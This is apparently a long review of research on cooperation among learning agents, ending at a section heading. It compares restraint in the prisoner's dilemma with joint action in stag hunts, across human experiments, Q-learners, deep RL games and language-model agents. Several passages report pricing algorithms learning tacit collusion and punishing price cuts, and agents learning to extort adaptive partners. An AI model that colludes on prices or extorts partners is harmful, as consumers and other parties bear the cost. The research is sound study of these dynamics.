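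People seem to learn the value of repetition only by playing several repeated games. In studies from the 1970s and 1980s, each person played one game per set of conditions, and a higher d made only a modest difference to cooperation. From the pooled data, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising d from about 0.1 to 0.9 in one version of the game would increase cooperation by 13 percentage points in a person's first game but by 61 points in the fifteenth.

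Even risk dominance does not guarantee restraint. In one game with d = 0.875, the loss from cooperating alone was 3.5 times the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection. The belief threshold was only 0.35, yet no more than 35% of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game. People may give more weight to the loss from misplaced trust than the threshold implies, or they may doubt that others will see the opportunity.

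Researchers disagree about which conditional strategies people use. In the 2011 experiment, constant defection and tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last action) together accounted for 80% of play by experienced participants. Tit-for-tat has the same belief thresholds as grim trigger because both lose one round to a constant defector. *Cooperation, but no reciprocity* (Breitmoser, 2013) proposes instead that people cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and choose at random after a mismatch. For players who can communicate before choosing their strategies, *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) derives a different critical value of d and finds that it helps predict what they do.

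### What repetition does for joint action

A stag hunter can use the same conditional strategy, hunting stag until its partner hunts hare and then always hunting hare. In the example stag hunt at d = 0.9, two conditional hunters earn 40 each. A hunter that always hunts hare earns 12 against a conditional hunter and 10 against another that always hunts hare. A conditional hunter whose partner always hunts hare loses 5 in the first round and then earns 1 per round, for a total of 4. The conditional strategy is therefore better when a hunter believes the chance that its partner is also conditional is above 6/(28 + 6), or about 0.18. In a single round, the belief threshold for hunting stag is 0.86.

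The table compares the belief thresholds of the two example games. It is a calculation from their payoffs, not an experimental result.

| d | Example prisoner's dilemma | Example stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.06 | 0.18 |

Joint action requires less confidence than restraint when d is below about 0.59, and more when d is above that. Joint hunting becomes risk-dominant at d = 0.625, close to restraint's threshold of 0.6.

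Most of the remaining gap at high d comes from the larger loss from acting alone in the stag hunt. A stag hunter who wrongly trusts a partner loses 6 in the first round (getting −5 instead of 1), while an agent that wrongly holds back in the prisoner's dilemma loses only 1 (getting 0 instead of 1). At d = 0.9, if the payoff for acting alone, S, were 0 in both games, the threshold would be 1/29 for the stag hunt and 1/17 for the prisoner's dilemma. If S were −5 in both, the thresholds would be 0.18 and 0.27. So when the loss from acting alone is equal, joint action is easier to trust than restraint, because its payoff is slightly higher in these examples and there is no temptation to exploit the partner.

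In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint depends on the threat of punishment, and players need memory to know whom to punish. Stag hunters who already hunt together need no threat, since neither wants to leave. In their game, memory mainly limits how much a hunter loses by trusting the wrong partner.

### What can a learner with one round of memory do?

These calculations compare finished strategies, but a learner has to discover one. A Q-learner can discover such a strategy if its state includes what both agents did in the previous round. The discount factor γ then has the same role as d.

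Each agent has two actions, so the previous round has four possible outcomes. The learner keeps a value for each action after each outcome, eight in all, and can end up with any of 16 strategies. *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) describes three of these that can form an equilibrium when both agents use them. One is to always defect, another is grim trigger, and the third is win-stay, lose-shift, under which an agent cooperates if both agents did the same thing in the previous round and defects otherwise.

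Win-stay, lose-shift can repair a mistake. If one agent defects by accident, both defect in the next round and both cooperate in the round after. Under grim trigger, both agents usually keep defecting after such an accident. At an exploration rate of 0.1 with random choices between two actions, each agent accidentally departs from its strategy in 5% of rounds. Two grim-trigger agents would then cooperate for about ten rounds on average before one of them defected. With only one round of memory, they would resume cooperating only if both cooperated by accident in the same round, which happens about once in 400 rounds.

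Win-stay, lose-shift has the drawback of punishing a defection for only one round. In the example prisoner's dilemma, an agent that defects gains 2 now (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 in the next round (1 instead of 3). Since the next round counts for less, the gain always outweighs the loss. If T were 4 instead of 5, defecting would gain only 1, and the punishment would be enough to deter it when γ is at least 0.5.

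*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) proves that self-play can lead Q-learners from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift. But the two players in the proof share a single table of values, which keeps them synchronised, and the conditions include optimistic starting values. Independent learners aren't synchronised and don't start with optimistic values unless someone sets them up that way.

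Q-learners and people cooperate in broadly the same games. Schaefer (2022), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation*, found correlations above 0.8 between their cooperation rates across repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Correlated rates can still differ in level, however. Normann and Werner (2026) found that their Q-learners tended to cooperate less than people, particularly when cooperation was risky or defecting was advantageous, and often used different strategies.

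### How did pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

Interest in such learners grew after *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested them in simulated markets. Each seller was a Q-learner that could see recent prices when setting its own. It had no instruction to cooperate and no way to communicate. A seller could earn more in the short run by undercutting a high price, so keeping prices high required restraint.

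The sellers usually settled on prices somewhat below what a monopolist would charge but well above the competitive level. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (Nisan and Zerah, 2026) puts their extra profit at about 70% of the gap between competitive and monopoly profits. The sellers also learned to punish a price cut by lowering their own prices for a while, then gradually returning to the earlier level. Prices fell as the number of sellers rose, but remained substantially above the competitive level with three or four.

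Economists call this tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices above the competitive level without an explicit agreement. The result is good evidence that independent learners can find restraint and a way to enforce it, but weaker evidence that they would do so in practice, because learning took hundreds of thousands of repetitions. At one price change an hour, 100,000 repetitions take more than 11 years, although Calvano and colleagues note that prices began to rise much earlier.

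Part of the delay comes from the number of prices. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) points out that with 15 prices to choose from, each of two sellers has to learn 3,375 values, compared with eight in a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's repeated prisoner's dilemma, Q-learners learned to cooperate, but only after so many rounds that their prison sentences would have added up to many lifetimes.

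### When high prices are only a failure to learn

High prices alone don't show that sellers have learned to enforce restraint. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier study by Waltman and Kaymak, in which Q-learners chose how much to produce. Some had no memory and weighed only the current round's profit, so they could neither punish a rival nor be deterred by punishment. Yet they restricted output even more than the learners with memory and foresight did, probably just because they had failed to learn that producing more would raise their profits.

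In later work, Calvano and colleagues called collusion "genuine" if rewards and punishments sustain it and "spurious" if the algorithms have merely failed to learn that undercutting is profitable. To tell the two apart, a researcher can make one seller cut its price and see how the others respond. If the collusion is spurious, a firm could profit by switching to an algorithm that undercuts, but if it is genuine, punishment by rivals may leave the firm worse off.

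Chica, Guo and Lerman (2026), in *Learning to Charge More*, prove that spurious restraint can last indefinitely. In their model, sellers explore for a limited time and then always choose the price with the highest estimated value. If all the values start at zero and every seller happens to charge a high price throughout the exploration period, only that price gets a positive value. The sellers then keep charging it and never learn that undercutting would have earned more.

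In a simplified version using the example prisoner's dilemma, agents without memory can lock in cooperation or defection after one round. Both agents start with estimates of 0 and a learning rate of 0.1. If both cooperate first, their estimate for cooperating rises to 0.3 and their estimate for defecting stays at 0. If they then stop exploring, they cooperate forever. If both defect first instead, their estimate for defecting rises to 0.1, and they defect forever once they stop exploring. Chica and colleagues show that sellers can lock in the competitive price in the same way, so chance during exploration decides the outcome. They also identify sets of learned values that produce grim trigger, and therefore genuine collusion.

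Agents without memory can also return to cooperation repeatedly because their estimates move together. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, call this spontaneous coupling. Suppose two such agents, each with a learning rate of 0.1, start by valuing cooperating at 2 and defecting at 3. Both defect and earn 1 each round, so after seven rounds their estimates for defecting fall below 2 and they switch to cooperating together. They now earn 3 and have no immediate reason to switch back. An agent that explores by defecting earns 5, but it needs about four such experiences before defecting looks better than cooperating again. If exploration is rare, cooperation can last a long time before the cycle restarts.

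Q-learners without memory can learn to cooperate, although policy-gradient learners without memory always learn to defect. A policy-gradient learner that follows the exact gradient responds to what its partner is doing now, whereas a Q-learner can act on an out-of-date estimate of an action it rarely tries. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) derives a formula that uses the learning rate and the payoffs to determine whether Q-learners without memory end up cooperating or defecting as they stop exploring. Chica and colleagues note that, under a common form of exploration, these Q-learners cooperate only if they learn fast enough. This may be because a fast learner's estimates mostly reflect the last few rounds, so they act as a crude memory.

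### Does restraint survive constant exploration?

In many pricing simulations, the algorithms gradually stop exploring, and a lucky outcome can then last forever. Abada and Lambin argued in 2023 that this decline in exploration causes much of the apparent collusion, and perhaps the apparent punishments too. An algorithm in a real market would probably have to keep exploring, because demand and competitors change.

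Meylahn and Schäfer kept exploration constant, so their Q-learners never settled permanently. They instead measured how often the learners cooperated. They simulated 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, each from ten starting points, for 200 million rounds. Grim trigger almost never appeared, while win-stay, lose-shift could last.

To predict when agents cooperate, they compared how easily chance could dislodge each strategy. In every state, a Q-learner prefers one action to the other by some margin, and a run of unusual rewards can reverse a small margin. Meylahn and Schäfer calculated the smallest margin under win-stay, lose-shift and the smallest under constant defection, and predicted that the strategy with the larger one would prevail. With an exploration rate of ε, cooperation should prevail if

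γ > 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)])

In the example prisoner's dilemma, the right side is at least 1.5. Since γ can't exceed 1, defection should prevail however much the agents value the future. If T were 3.2 instead of 5, a γ above about 0.77 would be enough at ε = 0.1. Restraint can therefore survive continued exploration only if the gain from breaking it is small. This requirement is much stricter than the one for grim trigger, which makes restraint an equilibrium in the example game when d is at least 0.5.

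The rule predicted well when mutual defection would stop dominating, scoring about 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always giving the same answer scores at most 0.5. It scored only 0.6 to 0.7 at predicting when agents would cooperate with each other more than half the time. Near the boundary, only one agent cooperated in many of the rounds, so mutual defection no longer dominated but restraint was not yet reliable.

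### Learners that cannot sustain restraint

Some learning methods rule out this kind of restraint. Nisan and Zerah call a learner domination-avoiding if it almost never uses an action when some other action would have earned more in nearly every past round. This seems like a minimal requirement for competent learning, and many standard methods meet it.

Defecting earns more in every round of the prisoner's dilemma, so a domination-avoiding learner almost entirely stops cooperating. Giving it memory doesn't help if it only keeps a separate record for each situation, because defecting earns more within each situation too. Nisan and Zerah extend this argument to a pricing market much like the one Calvano and colleagues used. Two domination-avoiding sellers end up charging prices within about two steps of the competitive price on their price list almost all the time.

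Q-learning avoids this result because its estimates include the value of the next state, so it can learn that a price cut leads to a price war. Nisan and Zerah compare this foresight to the marshmallow test, in which a child who waits gets a second sweet. Restraint here requires both memory and weight on future rewards.

The result does not cover every learner that tries to avoid regret. Over time, an external-regret minimiser earns almost as much as its best single fixed action would have earned, given what the others did. Nisan and Zerah prove that some such learners can sustain very high prices, although the two standard ones they simulated reached the competitive price.

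Domination-avoiding learners can, however, sustain a joint action. If both agents in the example stag hunt keep hunting stag, hunting hare would have earned less in every round, so neither has a reason to stop. Avoiding domination doesn't help them start, and a learner whose partner has nearly always hunted hare will stop trying stag. But these learners can sustain joint hunting and can't sustain restraint in the prisoner's dilemma, which is the opposite of what we would expect if joint action were harder.

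### When partners differ

Restraint backed by punishment also depends on what the partner has learned. Grondin and colleagues gave competing Q-learners different learning settings and found that it was difficult for all of them to earn more than competitive profits. Most earlier simulations gave every seller the same settings, but competing firms would be unlikely to choose matching settings by chance.

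People can disrupt an algorithm's restraint as well. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, used a Q-learner that had learned win-stay, lose-shift in simulations. In their market, two sellers that both charged the highest profitable price earned 120 each per round. A seller that undercut the other earned 180 in that round and 30 in the next, when it was punished. Undercutting doesn't pay if 120 + 120d ≥ 180 + 30d, or d ≥ 2/3. The experiment used d = 0.95, so the threat of punishment was easily strong enough to make undercutting unprofitable.

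Two copies of this algorithm kept prices at the maximum. But when 200 participants could choose in each game whether to use it, prices in the last game were lower than among 100 others who had no algorithm. Participants undercut the algorithm's prices, and some overrode its advice, which made others less willing to use it. The algorithm could make restraint worthwhile for a patient rival, but not every rival recognised this.

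The result is different when the experimenter decides how many sellers in each market are algorithms, as Werner (2025) did in *Algorithmic and Human Collusion*. In markets with two sellers, prices stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three sellers, algorithms weakened competition when most sellers used one and the human sellers were inexperienced. Learned restraint seems to last best where most sellers rely on similar algorithms.

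### Training against varied partners

Agents that remember much more than one round may still learn to defect. In the Google paper *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues trained neural-network agents on a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent could use the whole history of the current game, but when two independent learners trained only with each other, they ended in mutual defection. This happened with both a standard policy-gradient method and a new method that predicts how the game will continue.

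Defecting pays more against the near-random partners of early training, so both agents can learn to defect before either learns to reward cooperation.

Weis and colleagues then changed only the partners. Each agent played half of its games against another learner and half against a simple program with randomly set probabilities of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agent was not told which kind of partner it faced. With this mixture, both training methods led the learners to cooperate with each other.

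Further experiments traced how this happened:

1. An agent trained only against the varied programs learned to work out its partner's strategy during a game and adapt to it.
2. A new agent trained against a frozen copy of this adaptive agent learned to extort it, cooperating just enough to make the other cooperate while taking a larger share of the rewards.
3. Two extorting agents trained against each other each pushed the other towards cooperation, and both came to cooperate more.

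A simple form of extortion works in the example prisoner's dilemma. If an agent cooperates 70% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects, a patient partner does best by always cooperating. The partner earns 2.1 per round that way, compared with 1.9 for alternating and 1 for always defecting. The extorter then earns 3.6. The partner is exploitable because it can adapt, but its ability to adapt also gives the extorter a reason to cooperate some of the time. When both agents adapt and both extort, each can get more cooperation only by offering more.

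The agents had to discover for themselves whom they were facing. When Weis and colleagues told them this at the start of each game, the agents returned to mutual defection, even with the varied partners. An agent that knows its partner doesn't need to adjust during the game, so its partner has little to gain by trying to influence it. This information made restraint harder to learn here, although knowing a partner's policy in advance can make joint action much easier.

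The result comes from small networks in one game, but it shows that independent learners can reach restraint without a built-in model of how their partners learn, if their training includes partners whose behaviour is worth responding to. Weis and colleagues chose those partners for the agents, and the same learners defected without them.

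## What happens when cooperation takes many coordinated moves?

In most of the games so far, an agent hunts a stag simply by choosing "stag". Real hunters have to find the animal, approach it and strike at the same moment as their partners, and they can fail at any of these steps even if everyone wants to succeed. A payoff table for a single choice leaves out how hard it is to learn these steps.

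Suppose two agents in the example stag hunt both go after the stag but coordinate successfully only with probability s. If a failed attempt leaves each of them with the same payoff as hunting the stag alone, each earns 4s − 5(1 − s) on average. An agent can earn 3 from hares even if its partner is certain to go after the stag, so joining in is worthwhile only if s is above 8/9, or about 0.89. Until the pair is that skilled, each agent does better by chasing hares, which gives it no practice at hunting stag.

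Exploiting a partner may take a lot more skill than holding back, which usually takes little. Suppose an agent in the example prisoner's dilemma tries to exploit a cooperating partner, and earns 5 if it succeeds but only 2 if it fails, because it has wasted its time. Cooperating earns 3, so trying to exploit the partner earns more on average only if more than a third of the attempts succeed. A clumsy agent may therefore look restrained, but stop holding back once it becomes more skilled.

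### Cooperation as a way of behaving

Leibo and colleagues introduced sequential social dilemmas to bring these skills into the analysis. In such a game, agents act over many steps, and "cooperative" describes a whole policy instead of one action. The researchers train some agents in conditions that encourage cooperation and others in conditions that encourage defection. They then pair the agents in every combination and average their scores to get the payoffs R, S, T and P. The game is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs meet the same conditions as in a single-choice dilemma.

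For games with more than two agents, researchers use a Schelling diagram. It plots the reward an agent would get from cooperating and from defecting, depending on how many others cooperate. The diagram shows fear if defecting brings a higher reward when few others cooperate, and greed if it does when many cooperate.

### Apples and wolves

Leibo and colleagues studied two games in 2017, early in the history of deep reinforcement learning. Their agents learned independently, using deep Q-networks, which many researchers have since replaced with PPO.

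In Gathering, two agents collect apples worth 1 each. An agent can fire a beam at its rival, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. The attacker gets no reward for this, but has the apples to itself until the rival returns. Cooperation here means not attacking, a form of mutual restraint. After 40 million steps of training, agents attacked more if apples grew back slowly or if a successful attack removed the rival for longer. They attacked little when apples were so plentiful that one agent could not collect them all.

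In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance receives a reward. The reward is larger if both are within that distance, so the wolves cooperate by capturing the prey together. They did this more often when the bonus for a joint capture was larger or when they could be further apart and still share it. Some pairs found each other first and then hunted side by side. In other pairs, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

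Larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that larger networks made complex behaviour easier to learn, and the more complex behaviour was defection in Gathering and cooperation in Wolfpack. In Gathering, an agent can collect apples peacefully while paying little attention to its rival, but attacking requires aiming at a moving target. In Wolfpack, a wolf can hunt alone without considering its partner, but a joint capture requires the two to coordinate.

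The measured payoffs would not have predicted this difference, because they often formed a prisoner's dilemma in both games, although some settings of Wolfpack produced a stag hunt or a game of chicken. But the evidence on network size is limited because the experiment compared only two sizes and measured aggression by how often agents fired, whether or not they hit anything.

Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games. In Gathering, they attacked more, probably because the benefit of removing a rival, extra apples, comes only later. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, patience can support restraint. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the larger store helped agents dodge attacks more than it helped them aim, and gave wolves more opportunity to learn to coordinate.

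### Preserving a resource by accident

If agents hold back only because they lack the skill to do harm, training should destroy their restraint. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) observed this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, where twelve deep Q-learners shared a field of apples. At each step, an empty spot had a 10% chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples were nearby, a 1% chance if one or two were, and no chance if there were none.

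A single agent on a small map learned to harvest almost optimally without exhausting the apples. The twelve agents went through three phases:

1. At first they wandered at random and left plenty of apples to regrow. Their total harvest was already close to the highest it would ever be.
2. From about episode 900, they had become so good at finding apples that they stripped the field about halfway through each episode. At the worst point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random.
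3. From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered, and it eventually rose slightly above its original level.

The recovery came from agents removing one another, not from restraint. Each agent could fire a beam that removed another agent for 25 steps. The agents had stopped using it early on because it brought no immediate benefit, but once apples were scarce, they learned that removing a rival left more for them. As the fighting spread, fewer agents harvested at the same time, so the apples could regrow. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before an episode ended.

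Attacking a rival therefore helped preserve the resource, although it counts as defection in Gathering. Someone who counted only the remaining apples could mistake both the agents' early incompetence and their later fighting for mutual restraint.

In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It used the beam to keep the others out of a small territory, harvested sustainably inside it, and earned more than they did. It had a reason to leave some apples unpicked because it would collect the later ones itself. The other eleven agents depleted most of the rest of the map. When all the agents had beams, walls with a single entrance made territories easier to defend and the harvest less equal.

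### Holding back or cleaning up

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) compares a game that requires restraint with one that requires work. In Harvest, the restraint game, five agents share a similar apple field and have to leave enough apples for more to grow. In Cleanup, the work game, apples grow in a field whose water supply fills with waste. Each episode starts with too much waste for any apples to grow, so somebody has to leave the field and clean the water.

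Researchers call Harvest a commons dilemma, in which agents have an incentive to deplete something they share, and Cleanup a public goods dilemma, in which someone must give up reward to provide it. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) still uses this division. Cleanup requires agents to act, but it isn't a pure case of joint action, because an agent earns more by staying among the apples once enough others are cleaning. Similarly, a supporter in the voting game would rather leave the voting to others.

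Agents that learned from their own rewards failed at both games. They used A3C, a policy-gradient method that was common at the time. Hughes and colleagues then changed what the agents were trying to maximise, using a model of fairness from economics. With five agents, each agent's adjusted reward is

own reward − (α/4) × (total amount by which others are ahead) − (β/4) × (total amount by which others are behind)

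The α and β terms are crude models of envy and guilt, respectively. The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. Because agents receive rewards at different times, the formula compares running totals in which older rewards count for less.

Even a small β can matter because the penalty recurs at every step. If the totals shrink by 3% each step, an agent that collects one apple while the others collect none loses 0.05 on the first step and about 1.7 overall, which is more than the apple is worth.

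Guilt solved Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned up large amounts of waste. Agents that were ahead could reduce their guilt fastest by cleaning, which produced more apples for the others. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, because the guilt signal depended on the exact arrangement of the apples and was a poor guide to when an agent should hold back.

Envious agents solved Harvest because they could give up 1 unit of reward to fine another agent 50. If one rival is ten apples ahead, an envious agent loses 12.5 per step, so the fine is well worth imposing. Envious agents punished overharvesting as it happened, and one among five was enough to make the harvest sustainable. But the fines used up a large part of what the group earned. Envy did not help in Cleanup, because a fine penalizes idleness without making cleaning more attractive.

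When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy or guilt signal, its benefit disappeared. This suggests the signals helped mainly by giving agents immediate feedback on actions whose real effects came much later. Guilty agents were also easy to exploit, so guilt worked only when a large part of the group had it.

### Do newer algorithms do better?

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt nine games of this kind so that agents train at least 50 times faster. It tested independent PPO agents, first with individual rewards and then with rewards shared to different degrees. The results for five of the games follow.

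| Game | Return with own rewards | Best return with sharing | Own rewards as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest, open map | 67 | 420 | 16% |
| Clean Up | 0 | 1,780 | 0% |
| Gift Refinement | 105 | 505 | 21% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma Arena | 144 | 260 | 55% |
| Coop Mining | 446 | 741 | 60% |

With newer algorithms, agents that learn from their own rewards still exhaust the apples and leave the water dirty, so outdated algorithms alone do not explain the earlier failures.

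Agents did much better in Coop Mining, the joint-action game. An agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, while gold requires several miners and pays each of them more. Agents rewarded only for their own points earned 60% of the best result. They reached 98% when a point earned by another agent was worth a quarter as much to them as a point of their own. In the open-map version of Harvest, the restraint game, agents needed fully shared rewards. This difference counts against the claim that joint action is harder to learn than mutual restraint.

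The percentages exaggerate the contrast, however, because miners who never cooperate can still earn rewards from iron, while agents who never clean get no apples. Gold mined is a more direct measure of joint action. It was 298 when agents received only their own rewards and 522 when they shared rewards fully. This measure is also imperfect, since agents with the best degree of sharing mined only 204 but earned the highest return.

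A bigger problem for the comparison is that the games' incentives do not match their descriptions. In Guo and colleagues' Schelling diagrams, agents in Harvest on the open map have reason to defect out of fear but not greed, because each does better to hold back if all the others do, as in a stag hunt. In Coop Mining, the reason to defect is mainly greed, because a miner who ignores the gold can collect the iron that the others neglect.

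The length of the game may explain the incentives in Harvest. An agent that spares an apple can later eat some of the apples that grow because of it, unless a defector eats the last apples before it can. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by showing restraint if it can trust the others to do the same. But the diagrams also depend on which trained policies the researchers used to represent cooperation and defection, so other policies could give different incentives.

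Sharing all rewards equally was not always best. In Clean Up, agents earned 1,780 when another agent's point was worth half as much to them as their own, but 970 under equal sharing. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the credit assignment problem that comes with shared rewards.

### Hunting a monster

Tang and colleagues' games are closer to a stag hunt that unfolds over time. In Monster-Hunt, two agents move around a 5 × 5 grid with two apples and a monster that heads for the nearest agent. An apple is worth 2. Catching the monster together earns each agent 5, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. If the agents made a single choice between an apple and the monster, the belief threshold would be 4/7, or about 0.57.

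Ordinary policy-gradient learners fell short of the best available payoff, as did learners with shared rewards, learners with several kinds of extra exploration, and the best of many ordinary training runs. With reward randomisation, which trains agents on altered payoffs before returning to the real ones, pairs learned two ways to cooperate. Some stood in the same corner and waited for the monster. Others met first and then went after it together, which earned more. So a pair can learn an easy form of joint action and still miss a better one that takes more coordination.

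Escalation, also on a 5 × 5 grid, makes cooperation riskier the longer it lasts. Two agents earn 1 each if both step on a lit square, and a neighbouring square then lights up. If only one steps on it, that agent loses 0.9 times the number of joint steps so far. An agent that considers only the next step needs to be 47% sure that its partner will step too after one joint step, and 90% sure after ten. When Tang and colleagues removed the penalty during training, pairs learned the best strategy for the original game.

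Another experiment used a ten-round stag hunt in which agents could see the previous round's actions and hunting stag alone carried a penalty of 50. Repetition lowers the belief threshold from 0.98 for a single round to about 0.65 for a conditional strategy, but pairs trained on the real payoffs still scored 20 in total, the same as hunting hare in every round. Pairs trained on a version that rewarded only joint hunting scored about 75 out of a possible 80 in the original game, so the better equilibrium was available even though training on the real payoffs did not lead to it.

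### Losing cooperation in Agar.io

In the online game Agar.io, players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Tang and colleagues used a simplified version in which two learning agents hunt smaller, faster cells controlled by a script. The agents can catch more by surrounding the prey together, but the larger agent can also eat its partner. The standard version penalises an agent for any mass it loses, while the aggressive version does not.

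The table gives the average reward and the number of joint catches per episode. A joint catch is one made while the other agent is nearby.

| Training method | Standard: reward | Standard: joint catches | Aggressive: reward | Aggressive: joint catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 0.03 |
| Exploration bonus | 2.8 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| Best of many ordinary runs | 3.8 | 1.9 | 3.3 | 0.01 |
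| Reward randomisation with further training | 4.3 | 2.0 | 8.9 | 2.0 |

In the standard version, ordinary learners began to hunt together but did not keep it up. At some point one agent would accidentally eat the other and receive a large reward. The agents then became aggressive, and eventually they stayed apart and hunted alone. Agar.io requires both coordinated action and mutual restraint, because agents can surround their prey together only if neither eats the other.

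Training agents without the reward for eating a partner helped them cooperate. In the aggressive version, agents trained this way made 1.6 joint catches per episode, which rose to 2.0 with further training on the original payoffs. When the agents instead shared all rewards, the smaller one often waited in a corner for its partner to eat it, and joint catches almost disappeared.

These figures come from only three repetitions per method, and two agents can be near each other without working together. In the standard version, the best of many ordinary runs came close to matching reward randomisation, so ordinary learners can find joint hunting there given enough attempts.

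Tang and colleagues also trained an agent with a mixture of cooperative and competitive partners, then switched its partner halfway through a game. When the partner changed from competitive to cooperative, the agent earned 2.5 in the second half, compared with 3.6 for a specialist in cooperation and 1.1 for a specialist in competition. The agent had learned to recognise cooperation from its partner's behaviour.

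### When trust is not the obstacle

Learners can also fail to learn joint action when it requires very little trust. In *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma*, Yasir, Howes and colleagues (2024) placed two agents, a stag and two plants on a 5 × 5 grid. Both agents earned 25 if they entered the stag's square together. An agent that entered it alone lost 1, and one that reached a plant gained 2. Each agent could collect only one reward per episode, so it could not try again after a failed hunt.

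The belief threshold for these payoffs is 3/26, or about 0.12, so hunting is risk-dominant by a wide margin. Yasir and colleagues, however, call foraging risk-dominant.

Eight versions of the stag hunt differed in whether the agents and the stag started in fixed or random places, and whether the stag followed the nearest agent or moved at random. Pairs of independent PPO learners trained five times in each version. In five versions, they learned to hunt together much of the time. In the other three, all with a randomly moving stag, they almost always foraged. Better training settings and twelve times as many training iterations did not help.

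Lack of skill explains these failures better than lack of trust. Even if both agents always go for the stag, foraging earns more when they arrive together in fewer than about one attempt in nine. A stag that follows the agents is easier to catch than one that moves at random, because they can wait for it together instead of having to keep adjusting to it and to each other. Yasir and colleagues also trained a single controller to choose both agents' moves and maximise their combined reward. It did similarly badly with the same three versions, even though it had no partner to distrust.

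The researchers then removed the reward for foraging during the first half of training and added a small penalty for each step. The agents kept hunting together after the foraging reward returned, so the incentives were strong enough to sustain cooperation once the agents had learned how to do it. They earned about 15, 11 and 8 each in the three difficult versions, compared with about 2 from foraging.

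Yasir and colleagues attribute the failures to the environment's complexity, but the amount of randomness alone does not predict them. Agents failed when only the stag's movement was random, yet they learned to hunt when its starting place was random too. Perhaps the stag sometimes started where the agents could easily reach it together, giving them early successes to learn from.

### What would a fair comparison need?

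Harvest and Coop Mining differ in their maps, rewards and required skills, as well as in the kind of cooperation they involve. A fair comparison would vary the incentives independently of how difficult it is to cooperate. Existing games cover three of the four combinations of incentives and difficulty, though on different maps and with different learners.

| | Cooperating takes more skill | Defecting takes more skill |
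|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma payoffs | Wolfpack, in some settings | Gathering, in most settings that create a dilemma |
| Stag hunt payoffs | The 5 × 5 stag hunt with a randomly moving stag | A stag hunt in which hares are harder to catch |

Researchers could study the stag hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma with the same map and movements, changing only the payoffs. In the grid-world stag hunt that Gonzales and colleagues used, each agent picks up a stag or a hare, then walks up to the other agent and interacts with it, and their payoffs depend on what the two are carrying. Prisoner's Dilemma Arena uses a similar procedure with tokens for cooperating and defecting. Researchers could then make either the cooperative or the defecting item harder to collect, for example by requiring two agents to lift it.

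Reward sizes and episode lengths would also have to match, because longer episodes give agents time to retaliate. Each agent should have its own neural network, to avoid the shared habits that come with self-play.

Shcherbinin and colleagues provide a simpler comparison, which uses the same learning method in both games and requires no physical skill. Ordinary policy gradients led to joint hunting from about a quarter of starting points in their stag hunt, but stayed close to the lowest possible level of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Joint action was easier for these learners than mutual restraint, but they only had to choose to hunt together. The agents chasing a randomly moving stag also had to learn how to catch it.

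## Do language-model agents restrain themselves more readily than they coordinate?

The learners described so far started with random or arbitrary behaviour and learned everything from rewards. An agent built on a language model has already been trained to predict huge amounts of human text, including textbook discussions of the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, and then to follow instructions. When an experimenter describes a game in words, the model can make a reasoned choice in the first round.

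The model itself usually stays the same throughout the game, while the experimenter adds the results of each round to its prompt. Most of these experiments therefore measure dispositions that models already have, and give little evidence about how hard either kind of cooperation is to learn.

Text that a model reads during an experiment can still change its behaviour, though not always for the better. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025), groups of four models played a ten-round public goods game in which players could pay to punish one another. Some groups first played three shorter games, including two kinds of prisoner's dilemma. After each shorter game, another model wrote a brief strategic lesson, which the players saw in later games. Groups with these lessons earned 153.6 tokens per player in the public goods game, compared with 211.7 for groups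 that played only that game.

When bland advice replaced the lessons, the average rose to 251.1, so the lessons, not the earlier games, had lowered it. The lessons recommended defecting early in three-round games, which is reasonable there, but the players carried this over to a longer game where punishment was possible. About 62% of the players' written reasoning showed this pessimism after the lessons, compared with less than 5% after bland advice.

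### Taking turns

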